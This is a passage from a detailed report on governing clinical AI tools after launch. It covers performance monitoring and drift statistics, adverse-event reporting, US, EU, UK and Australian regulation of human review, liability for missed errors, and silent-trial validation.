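Continuing to compare a tool's predictions with outcomes can reveal drift, but a tool that helps patients will distort the comparison, as CHARTwatch may have done. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra help, and the tool flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50. If staff respond to the alerts and prevent half of the 40 deteriorations, only 20 of the 100 flagged patients will deteriorate, and the tool will look less accurate than it is.

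| | Staff ignore the alerts | Staff act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 |
| Recorded sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Recorded PPV | 40% | 20% |

The model is the same in both columns, but it looks much worse in the second because 20 patients recovered. If everyone ignored the tool, its figures would stay good. A hospital that switched it off because of the figures in the second column would lose the benefit.

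The ways around this all have drawbacks. The hospital could count a flagged patient as a true case if she needed a treatment that only a deteriorating patient would get. But doctors may order that treatment because of the alert, so the label would again depend on clinicians' decisions. The hospital could instead withhold the alert for a small random share of patients and measure accuracy on them. This keeps the alert from affecting the measurement, but it is hard to justify once staff believe the alerts save lives. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* recommends treating a worrying signal from monitoring as a reason to start a more rigorous study. This seems sensible, provided the hospital can suspend the tool in the meantime if the signal is bad enough.

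### What a monitoring plan contains

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) recommends tracking drift, results for patient subgroups, repeated overrides by staff, safety events and version changes. It also recommends deciding in advance what will trigger recalibration, suspension or retirement.

| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Metric | Sensitivity and PPV; share of patients flagged; share of inputs missing |
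| Subgroups | Each campus; patients with cancer; racial and ethnic groups |
| Interval | Flags and missing inputs every week; sensitivity after every 100 sepsis cases |
| Trigger | 28 or more missed cases in 100, or a weekly flag rate 50% above normal |
| Owner | A named sepsis nurse, supported by an analyst |
| Authority to suspend | The owner can silence alerts the same day; the AI committee decides within a week whether to restore them |

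Subgroups need separate performance figures because, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* notes, a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital, device generation or patient group. If one sepsis patient in ten has cancer, and a tool's sensitivity falls from 80% to 50% for those patients but stays at 80% for the rest, its overall sensitivity falls only to 77%.

The weekly figures are useful because they don't depend on outcomes. In a hospital with 500 inpatients, a rise in the flag rate from 9% to 21%, as in early 2020, would increase the number of patients flagged each day from 45 to 105. An analyst would notice within days, long before anyone had worked out which of those patients had sepsis.

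Text-generating tools need a different approach, since no single outcome shows whether a visit note was right. For note-drafting software, *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before looking at the draft, then compare the two. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would write one extra note daily. Clinicians write first because it is hard to notice what a fluent draft has left out.

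When staff can create their own uses for a tool, the number of things to monitor grows quickly. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a platform at one health system that searches and summarises patients' records. Staff ran 752 different saved tasks 15,322 times, and only two tasks had completed central review for use across the system. The study recommends logging everything, letting people report errors on the screen where they see them, and reviewing a task more closely as more people use it. It followed the platform for only 29 days after it opened to everyone, so it can't show whether these measures catch errors in the long run.

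### How many cases it takes to notice a fall

The example plan sets the trigger at 28 missed cases because a tool that had not got worse would rarely miss that many by chance. If the sepsis alert had a sensitivity of 80% at launch and still does, it should miss about 20 of the next 100 sepsis cases, but it might miss 17 or 24 by chance. Each trigger below is the lowest number of missed cases that a tool still at 80% sensitivity would reach less than 5% of the time.

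| Sepsis cases checked | Expected misses | Misses that trigger a review | Chance of noticing a fall to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 16 | 43% |
| 100 | 20 | 28 | 70% |
| 150 | 30 | 39 | 88% |

With 50 cases, the hospital would miss a ten-percentage-point drop in sensitivity more often than not, but a fall to 60% would set off the trigger about 90% of the time.

At Michigan's sepsis rate of 4.1%, a hospital with 1,000 encounters a month would collect 150 cases in under four months, while the 25-bed hospital with 46 cases a year would need more than three years. A subgroup that makes up a tenth of a hospital's cases would take ten times as long to reach the same number.

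These figures are optimistic because they treat the 80% as exactly right. If the launch figure also came from a small sample, the hospital would need roughly twice as many cases in each period. Checking more often increases the risk of false alarms. A 5% risk at each monthly check adds up to a 46% risk of at least one over a year, and staff who have investigated several may stop taking them seriously. One remedy is a cumulative chart, which adds up small shortfalls from case to case and triggers a review only when the total passes a limit. Small hospitals that pool their cases need to be running the same version of the tool, and pooling will still hide a fault that affects only one of them.

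### What researchers have found in practice

Researchers have published little about how hospitals monitor live tools. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) found 39 sources on monitoring methods. About a third were opinion pieces or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. The paper found one guideline, which gave limited help with choosing metrics and statistics.

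Little had improved by 2026. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* searched for studies of what happens to clinical AI after its developers finish building it, and found only 18. Some were silent trials, methods papers or studies of governance, so fewer than 18 monitored a tool in clinical use. Most of the evidence from tools in use came from radiology and from rich countries. In a separate review of 25 reviews, El Arab and colleagues found little agreement on how far performance has to fall before a hospital acts, or on what it should then do. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) concluded from 22 studies that continuous surveillance was underused.

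This is hard to reconcile with the national survey, in which 79% of US hospitals using predictive AI said they monitored at least a few of their models. Many hospitals may be monitoring their models without publishing the results, or checking very little and calling it monitoring. The scoping review of 18 studies can't show which, because it did not systematically search hospitals' own reports, vendors' documents or regulators' databases.

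*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* looked back at two AI deployments to assess how ready each had been at the start. Paperwork on data and purchasing was relatively complete, while local validation, staff readiness and the rules for monitoring and stopping the tool were less complete. The researchers did not test whether different assessors would have given the same scores, and two deployments are too few to generalise from. The pattern is still plausible, because a hospital needs purchasing paperwork to sign a contract but can launch a tool without rules for stopping it.

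#### The review of 12 deployment studies

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None of the studies described a formal arrangement for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil's article doesn't identify the review, so readers can't use it to check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as a formal arrangement.

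Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" goes further than the finding, because oversight may exist even if a study doesn't report it. Researchers who write about building and launching a tool may not describe the committee that later runs it, and some studies end before there is much to report. At least one hospital, St. Michael's, had doctors and nurses on its CHARTwatch committee long after launch.

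Published guidance may partly explain why so little is reported about oversight after launch. Evans (2026) reviewed 32 frameworks and reporting guidelines and found none that suggested involving health professionals in post-market surveillance. A team could follow that guidance closely without being prompted to set up such oversight or write about it.

### Why harm goes unreported

Hospitals have systems for reporting errors, but staff have to notice an error before they can report it. If a sepsis alert's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, it misses ten more patients in every 100 with sepsis. The nurse on duty sees each of them as a patient whose sepsis came on without warning. She cannot know that the tool would have flagged the patient a year earlier, so she has no reason to report an error.

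In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 adverse event reports about AI-enabled devices from the FDA's public database. They judged that the AI might have been involved in 108 of them (25%). Another 148 (34%) gave too little information to tell.

An earlier study, *More than algorithms* (Lyell and colleagues, 2023), classified 266 reports about machine-learning devices. Problems with input data contributed to 82% of the events, which suggests that hospitals should monitor inputs as well as predictions. Only 7% of the events came from how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to involve harm. The true share could be higher, because manufacturers may learn of a broken machine more easily than of a doctor who misread a correct output.

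More recent work has not found that reporting improved. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the reports for about 950 AI devices and concluded that the existing system was insufficient for judging their safety.

Recalls are slightly stronger evidence, because the company or the regulator has confirmed a problem. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 authorised devices to 182 recalls, most commonly caused by diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, when a hospital might still be getting used to a new product. But a device may have no recalls because it is safe or because nobody is checking it. Studies that start from the FDA's list also leave out software the agency never cleared,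 including the Epic deterioration index.

In August 2026, Taylor reported in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* that ECRI, a US nonprofit that studies medical errors and unsafe equipment, had opened its network to AI-related risks, giving hospitals another place to report them. If three hospitals each report one strange output from the same product, ECRI may recognise a pattern that none of them could see alone. But voluntary reports can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported or how often staff used the tool without trouble.

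### Morbidity and mortality reviews for AI

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences to learn from deaths and complications without assigning blame. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose the same for AI. A clinician who notices a failure or near miss would record the tool, the input, the output, what a safe output would have been and what happened next. Investigators would add the software version and the logs. If the logs were missing, they would still hold the review and treat the gap as a problem to fix.

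Reviewers then break each case down into a trigger, a mechanism, an effect on care and a corrective action. One example involves methotrexate, a drug that many patients take once a week and that can be fatal if taken every day. The trigger is an incomplete medication history and a pill bottle from elsewhere that indicates daily doses. The mechanism is that the software relies on the bottle's label and fails to detect a well-known hazard. The effect on care is an unsafe refill recommendation. The corrective action includes an automatic check on how often the patient takes the drug and a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills.

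Case review can find problems that monitoring misses, because one bad refill among thousands of good ones would barely change an accuracy figure. It can also find faults outside the model, such as a screen that hides where a dose came from. Each review is supposed to end with a named owner and a deadline.

There is little evidence so far that the method works. Mui and colleagues tried it on five illustrative cases, and two reviewers agreed on all 20 classifications. Both reviewers had helped write the proposal, so other people might agree less often. Mui and colleagues did not test whether hospitals that hold these reviews repeat fewer mistakes. The method also depends on someone noticing the failure, so it will do little about patients whom an alert silently misses.

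### Who pays for monitoring

Thorough checks take a lot of staff time. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models for advance care planning* (Lu et al., 2022) describes an audit of two models at Stanford that took 115 hours over eight to ten months. At that rate, a hospital auditing 40 models every year would need about 2,300 hours annually, or more than one full-time employee.

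Finding missed cases is especially time-consuming. In the Michigan example, 16 of the 812 unflagged patients had sepsis, or about 2%. A doctor who reviewed the records of 200 unflagged patients, at 15 minutes each, would spend 50 hours to find about four missed cases. Starting with patients whose records already show sepsis would take much less time, but it would overlook the patients whose sepsis nobody recognised.

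Unless the contract provides otherwise, the hospital bears these costs, while the vendor earns the same whether or not anyone checks. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) suggests that developers track drift and system stability, while the organisations using the tool check that it is safe in daily work. This is reasonable, since a vendor with 100 customers can write the monitoring software once and may see a fault at several hospitals before any of them does. But hospitals often keep their data separate, and a vendor can't calculate sensitivity without outcomes from its customers.

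A hospital has the most power to secure monitoring before it signs the contract. It can require the vendor to supply performance figures for each version and to pay for retesting after any changes the vendor chooses to make. It should also insist on access to the logs so it can check for faults itself, because a vendor that has to pay for repairs has a reason not to look closely.

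## What laws and accreditors require of human review and explanation

A hospital can negotiate its own checks on an AI tool, but legislators, regulators and accreditors also set rules. Many of these rules rely on a clinician to review the tool's output, and some exempt a product from closer regulation because a clinician can check it. Few require anyone to show that the review catches errors.

### The FDA's exemption for software that clinicians can check

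In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, so companies can sell it without FDA clearance. The software must meet four criteria, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) sets out in full:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
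2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or published guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or recommends options to her.
4. Its purpose includes letting her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

To meet the fourth criterion, a developer should describe the software's inputs, methods, validation and limitations in plain language, according to the National Law Review. The screen should also show enough information about the patient for the clinician to judge the recommendation.

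The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria twice in January 2026. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the version of 6 January, which replaced guidance from 2022. The agency replaced that version on 29 January, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists the guidance as final. The criteria are law, but the guidance is a non-binding explanation of how the agency currently interprets them.

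Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. An example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. If the software also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA would still regulate it.

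Urgency also affects whether software is regulated as a device. The guidance allows software to predict a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the same software remains a regulated device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), the FDA used to treat time-critical decisions as a problem under the third criterion but now treats them under the fourth, because a clinician may not have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation. The agency still hasn't defined "time-critical".

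A sepsis score built from routine vital signs and single blood results might pass the first criterion, since the FDA generally doesn't count occasional measurements as a pattern. But if the score predicts sepsis within the next few hours, it would probably fail the fourth criterion, even if the screen listed every input. A tool that predicts deterioration over the next three days is harder to classify.

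The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a developer can meet it without measuring whether clinicians read the explanation or can recognise a bad recommendation. This makes the criterion a weak safeguard for a complex model, because a doctor may see all the inputs and still not know why the model combined them as it did. The 2026 guidance doesn't resolve this problem, and Covington notes that it doesn't address AI.

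### Disclosing how a tool was built

A second federal rule, HTI-1, applies to companies that sell certified health-record systems. Since January 2025, a company that supplies a predictive tool as part of such a system has had to give users information about the tool, including its intended use, training data, validation and known limits. A hospital could use this information to check whether a sepsis model takes antibiotics as an input, or whether anyone has tested the model outside the hospitals that supplied the training data. The rule doesn't set a minimum accuracy or require a doctor to read the information before acting on a score.

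The US health department proposed removing these AI disclosure requirements in December 2025 as part of HTI-5, a broader effort to reduce the burden on software companies. Conteh and colleagues still list the disclosure rule as a current federal requirement in their October 2026 review, but their searches ended in January, so the review can't confirm whether the department has since finalized the repeal. A hospital that relies on these disclosures would be safer requiring them in its contract, which would remain binding if the rule were repealed.

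Conteh and colleagues also found that federal oversight is split among several agencies. The FDA reviews tools before sale, the health-IT office certifies record systems, and Medicare's administrators influence hospitals through payment and quality rules. A hospital may therefore comply with each agency's rules even if no one has checked how its staff use a tool.

### State laws on coverage denials and AI messages

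California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health plans and insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on the basis of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Insurers must also let state regulators inspect the tool and must periodically review its performance.

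Software can still approve requests by itself, which is sensible because a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave the patient without treatment. But SB 1120 sets no minimum review time for each case and doesn't require insurers to measure how often their reviewers correct the software. The law also doesn't cover the many employers that pay for their workers' care directly, because federal law largely exempts their plans from state insurance rules.

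Other rules put more emphasis on the reviewer's judgement. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance programme for older Americans, require a professional with relevant expertise to review such denials. Lawsuits have alleged that some insurers' doctors did not give such cases real thought.

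Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, a clinic that uses generative AI to write to patients about their health must tell them so and explain how to reach a person. The clinic can omit this notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. A quick glance might qualify as review, and it could look the same to an inspector as a careful check of the patient's record.

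Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates, following the state medical board's standards for records. They must also tell patients that they are using AI.

### Guidance from the Joint Commission

The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals, so its advice can influence hospitals even in states without AI laws. In September 2025 it published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends that organisations set up AI governance, protect data, tell patients about AI where appropriate, train staff, assess bias and monitor quality after launch. It also encourages organisations to report safety problems confidentially so that other hospitals can learn from them.

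The guidance is voluntary and is not an accreditation standard, so a hospital can ignore it without losing accreditation. Its advice on monitoring could help a hospital find out whether reviewers catch mistakes. This flexibility helps small hospitals, but it also means that accreditation doesn't assure patients that anyone has tested the hospital's AI or its reviewers.

### What the EU will require, and when

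The EU's AI Act has the most detailed duties on human oversight, but they don't yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage and setting prices for health insurance.

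AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the product. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment meets this condition. Three articles matter most for human review.

Article 13 requires the manufacturer to make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, foreseeable risks and oversight arrangements. The article doesn't necessarily require a reason for every prediction. For a system that reads scans, information about which kinds of image it handles badly might be more useful than a heatmap.

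Article 14 requires the manufacturer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.

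These duties could change before 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the medical device rules so that the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to devices. The Commission could add similar requirements to device law later.

The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made by computers without human involvement when those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. European data protection authorities advise that the human involvement must be more than token, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The restriction could apply when an insurer uses software to refuse cover. It is less relevant when a doctor consults a risk score and then decides for herself, although a court could look at whether she really made the decision.

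### What the UK Commission recommended

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, set up a National Commission in September 2025 to advise on AI in healthcare. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. The government accepted all of them on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Accepting them did not by itself create new duties for hospitals or doctors.

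The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes a proposal for new models to start under close supervision and tight limits, which it compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A model would get fuller authorisation once it had proved safe and effective in real care. The Commission also recommended continuous monitoring, a public source of safety information about individual devices, and stronger powers for the MHRA. If the MHRA asks for evidence from the supervised period, that evidence could show how clinicians and software perform together.

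HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports a recommendation that contracts set out which risk controls the manufacturer and the healthcare provider will each supply, so that frontline staff don't carry the whole burden after launch. Another recommendation would give hospitals a toolkit for judging whether they are ready to use a product. The safety investigator HSSIB, in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), particularly welcomed a recommendation for guidance to manufacturers on human factors, meaning how people actually use equipment and make mistakes with it.

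Some of this work has started. According to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026), the MHRA is testing ways to monitor AI devices after launch. It has also promised draft guidance on changes to these devices by the end of 2026 and will consult next year on how to classify them. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity and skills to implement and monitor AI safely.

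### When a scribe becomes a medical device

Current UK guidance treats some AI scribes as outside device regulation if they only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), is concerned that many scribes now do more than this.

Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reports on the TGA's review of 12 widely used scribes. Eight had functions that probably made them medical devices, two were unlikely to be devices, and the TGA needed more information about the other two. The review shows that products sold for paperwork had acquired clinical functions, though not that the eight gave bad advice. The TGA also found that some suppliers may not have considered the rules.

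If a patient mentions chest pain and an AI scribe writes it down, the scribe is recording the consultation. If it then suggests angina or recommends a heart scan, Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) is likely to treat it as a medical device. Some such tools don't have to be listed on the national register of approved products, but they must still meet device requirements. To qualify for that exemption, a scribe can't analyse information from another medical device and must show how it generated its recommendation.

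Like the FDA's, the Australian exemption depends partly on a clinician being able to see the basis for a recommendation. This may be difficult with an AI scribe. The doctor can check the note against her memory of the consultation, but to check a suggested diagnosis she also has to think of conditions the scribe left out.

### What these rules assume about the reviewer

To correct an AI error, a reviewer needs enough time to examine the case, information beyond the AI's output, the skill to recognise a mistake and the authority to act. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it.

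The rules cover some of these needs better than others. California's coverage law addresses skill and authority by allowing only a competent professional to deny coverage. The FDA exemption mainly addresses information. Article 26 of the EU Act covers competence, authority and support, which could include enough staff, but it doesn't specify how much time a reviewer should have.

Even the FDA's concern with urgent decisions doesn't address workload. A doctor might have a week to decide about one patient but also have 200 other recommendations to review. In the Michigan example, the updated sepsis model flagged 188 of every 1,000 patients. At five minutes each, reviewing those patients once would take nearly 16 hours of staff time. A hospital could provide a detailed explanation for every flag and still leave staff no time to read them.

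Staff may also be allowed to overrule a tool but find it hard to do so in practice. A nurse may have to write a justification each time they reject an alert, while accepting it takes one click. A junior doctor may worry about disagreeing with a tool that the hospital's managers have promoted. A regulator could look for these problems by watching people work, or by asking them how often they disagreed with the tool and what happened next.

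#### Which rules require proof

Most of the rules require a reviewer, or information for a reviewer, without requiring evidence that the review works.

| Rule or guidance | What it asks for | Evidence that review works | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA exemption | Software whose basis a clinician can review | None required | Statute in force; guidance not binding |
| HTI-1 | Information on how predictive tools were built | None required | Applied from January 2025; repeal proposed |
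| California SB 1120 | A qualified professional decides denials | Periodic review of the tool, with no separate test of reviewers | In force |
| Joint Commission guidance | Governance, training and monitoring | Monitoring recommended | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Effective oversight by competent people | Manufacturer must assess oversight measures; no clinical trial required | Applies to devices from August 2028 |
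| UK Commission | Shared duties and monitoring in use | Real-world evidence recommended | Accepted by government; not yet law |

Some of the strongest evidence requirements apply to products that don't qualify for the FDA exemption. For certain software that helps find and diagnose disease on scans, FDA regulations require manufacturers to show that the software improves radiologists' performance, which means testing people and software together. The results don't establish that a busy radiologist at a particular hospital will do as well as those in the manufacturer's study.

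One can reasonably argue that not every tool needs such a study. For a small clinic using simple software that lists guideline treatments, a trial could cost more than the software. But a company or hospital that relies on human review to make a risky tool acceptable should have evidence that reviewers can spot the tool's likely errors, because the controlled trials of AI-assisted clinicians give good reason not to assume they can.

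### Who pays when the reviewer misses an error

Suppose software misses a bleed on a brain scan and the radiologist signs a report saying the scan is normal. To win a US malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the radiologist's care fell below the accepted professional standard and caused harm. The software's mistake doesn't excuse her if a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. She could also face a claim if she rejected a correct warning without good reason.

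The patient may also sue the hospital or the software company. A hospital is usually responsible for its employees' negligence, and it may itself be at fault for choosing a poor tool or failing to maintain it. A claim against the company can be harder, because the patient may have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused the harm despite the radiologist's review. If the company sold the software as support for a clinician's judgement, it can argue that the radiologist made the final decision.

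Health Tech World's *AI could bring healthcare liability challenges, experts warn* reports that legal experts worry the parties may blame one another or have contracts that reallocate liability. Michelle Mello of Stanford's law school said that courts could resolve these issues, but that early inconsistency and uncertainty would raise costs for everyone.

In the US, a doctor's insurer or employer often pays damages on her behalf, and in England a state-backed scheme generally covers negligence claims against NHS hospitals. She still has good reason to care who is blamed, because she may face a disciplinary investigation or harm to her reputation.

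#### The case for holding clinicians responsible

The clinician is often the last person who can stop a bad recommendation, and she may have information that the software lacks. If a patient tells her about a drug allergy and she accepts a prescription that ignores it, blaming only the software company would make little sense. Holding her responsible gives her a reason to check and gives the patient someone who has to answer for the decision.

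Many clinicians want to keep that responsibility. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026), which summarises 761 responses, found strong agreement that AI should support professional judgement and not replace it. Healthcare professionals stressed that clinical accountability should remain, but respondents disagreed about who should be liable when AI contributes to harm. Respondents chose to take part, so they may not be representative.

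#### The case against

Liability can make a clinician check an AI tool's output more carefully only if she is able to check it. Threatening her with a lawsuit won't stop a vendor from changing the model without notice or a hospital from giving her only 30 seconds for each case. It may encourage defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary scans whenever the software flags a remote possibility. If she bears most of the blame, the vendor and the hospital also have less reason to make the tool safer.

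The UK Commission recognised the danger of clinicians becoming a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* quotes Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal cases, agreeing that clinicians shouldn't answer for risks they can't realistically manage. She was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. Medical Protection has an interest in limiting doctors' liability, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

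A fairer approach would hold each party liable for what it controls. The doctor would be liable for ignoring the allergy her patient mentioned, the hospital for giving her too little time or failing to monitor the tool, and the manufacturer for a defect in the model. This would be harder to apply when several failures combine, and patients could face a longer case while the defendants argued over their shares. One solution is to let the patient recover the full amount from any responsible party and have the defendants divide the cost afterwards.

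The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to bring claims against manufacturers. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, and a court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. The directive won't help a patient whose doctor ignored a correct warning or whose hospital used a sound product with too few staff, so negligence claims will still matter.

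## Testing a tool with clinicians before it affects care

Few rules require proof that human review works, so a hospital that wants proof usually has to produce it itself. It can do this through human-in-the-loop validation, which tests a tool together with the people who will use it. If the hospital tests in stages, the tool affects patients only after passing cheaper and safer tests.

| Stage | What goes in | What the hospital measures | What it can reveal | What it can't show |
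|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The hospital's past records | Sensitivity, specificity, PPV | Poor accuracy on local patients | Whether live data arrive complete and on time |
| Silent trial | Live data, with outputs hidden from staff | Accuracy, missing data, delays, number of alerts | Broken data connections, a changed mix of patients | How staff will react to an alert |
| Clinicians judge sampled outputs | A random sample of outputs, with the patients' records | Share of outputs that are wrong or unsafe | Bad advice that an accuracy figure hides | Rare errors, or whether a busy clinician would notice them |
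| Simulation | Practice cases, some with planted errors, and real users | Decisions, time taken, errors caught | Confusing screens, badly timed alerts | Behaviour after months of use |
| Limited launch | Real patients, with a comparison group | Staff responses, workload, patients' outcomes | Alerts that staff ignore | Rare harms, or results at other sites |
| Wider use | All the intended patients | Accuracy, incidents, workload | Drift, rarer failures | What would have happened without the tool |

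The passing standard for each stage should cover more than accuracy. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026) gives reasons to delay a launch even if the model is accurate, such as a lack of capacity for follow-up tests. Suppose a heart-screening tool flags 60 patients a week in a silent trial, but the hospital has only 20 free appointments a week for heart scans. If the tool launched, the waiting list would grow by 40 patients a week.

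### From past records to live data

A retrospective test is quick because the hospital already knows what happened to the patients. In *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a Swedish radiologist describes checking a tool on between a hundred and a thousand local cases before launch. Whether that is enough depends on how common the disease is. If one scan in 100 shows the disease, 100 scans will include about one example and 1,000 about ten. The hospital can add more scans known to show the disease to estimate sensitivity better, but the PPV will then look too high unless the hospital corrects for the added scans.

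Testing on past records can also make a tool look better than it will be in use. Corbin and colleagues (2023), in *DEPLOYR*, silently ran 12 models that make predictions about laboratory tests, and found that AUROCs were generally several percentage points lower than on past data. One likely reason was that the archive included information that wasn't available when the model had to make its prediction. They recommend using the silent trial's figures for the final decision on whether to launch.

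The drop can be much larger. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model developed at a children's hospital in Toronto for babies with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. The model uses ultrasound images to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on past images but 0.50 in a silent trial on 150 new patients in 2020, in which it labelled every kidney as obstructed.

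The team first suspected that the patient population had changed, since the new patients were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

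Kwong and colleagues had used the first silent trial to find the fix, so they needed new patients to test it. They retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 202 patients. The model had an AUROC of 0.91 and a sensitivity of 97%, but its specificity was 54%, so it still flagged nearly half of the kidneys that didn't need surgery.

They also checked subgroups and reported a sensitivity above 90% in each one, but some of those figures are based on very few cases. The second trial included only six obstructed kidneys from girls and only one from a child with swelling on both sides, so the 100% sensitivity for the latter group means that the model correctly identified one obstructed kidney.

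#### What a silent trial should count

Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Silent evaluations don't have to include subgroup checks or any study of how staff work, so the number of them is weak evidence of how thorough they were. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* treats both subgroup checks and stress tests on difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants, as core parts of the silent stage.

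Campanella and colleagues built software for running silent trials of tools that read tissue slides, and used it at three institutions. The software records failed runs and how long results take, which a team could overlook if it scored only completed predictions. Suppose a tool catches 90% of true cases when it returns a result, but returns one in time for only 80% of patients. If the missing results are spread evenly across patients, the tool will catch only 72% of cases in practice.

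A silent trial can also show that a condition is rarer than it was in the test data. In spring 2020, a hospital silently ran a model that predicted from chest X-rays whether COVID-19 patients would deteriorate within 96 hours. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* reports that deterioration followed 10.1% of the 375 examinations, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test data. That difference would lower the positive predictive value (PPV) of a model with 80% sensitivity and specificity from about 50% to 31%.

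That trial included only 38 examinations followed by deterioration. If a tool caught 30 of the 38, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 64% to 89%. A hospital that sets a trial's length in weeks may therefore have too few cases to judge the tool. It would do better to base the length on how many true cases it needs.

A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to a model's alerts, because they don't see them. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) argues that such a trial can test delays, missing data and coverage, but that assessing the model's benefits and the unnecessary checks it causes requires a separate comparative study.

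### Deciding what the right answer was

The hospital needs a reference judgement to tell whether an output is wrong. Sometimes a later fact, such as a biopsy result, provides one, but that fact may depend on a doctor's decision. For example, Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery for it, so their reference partly reflects when surgeons choose to operate.

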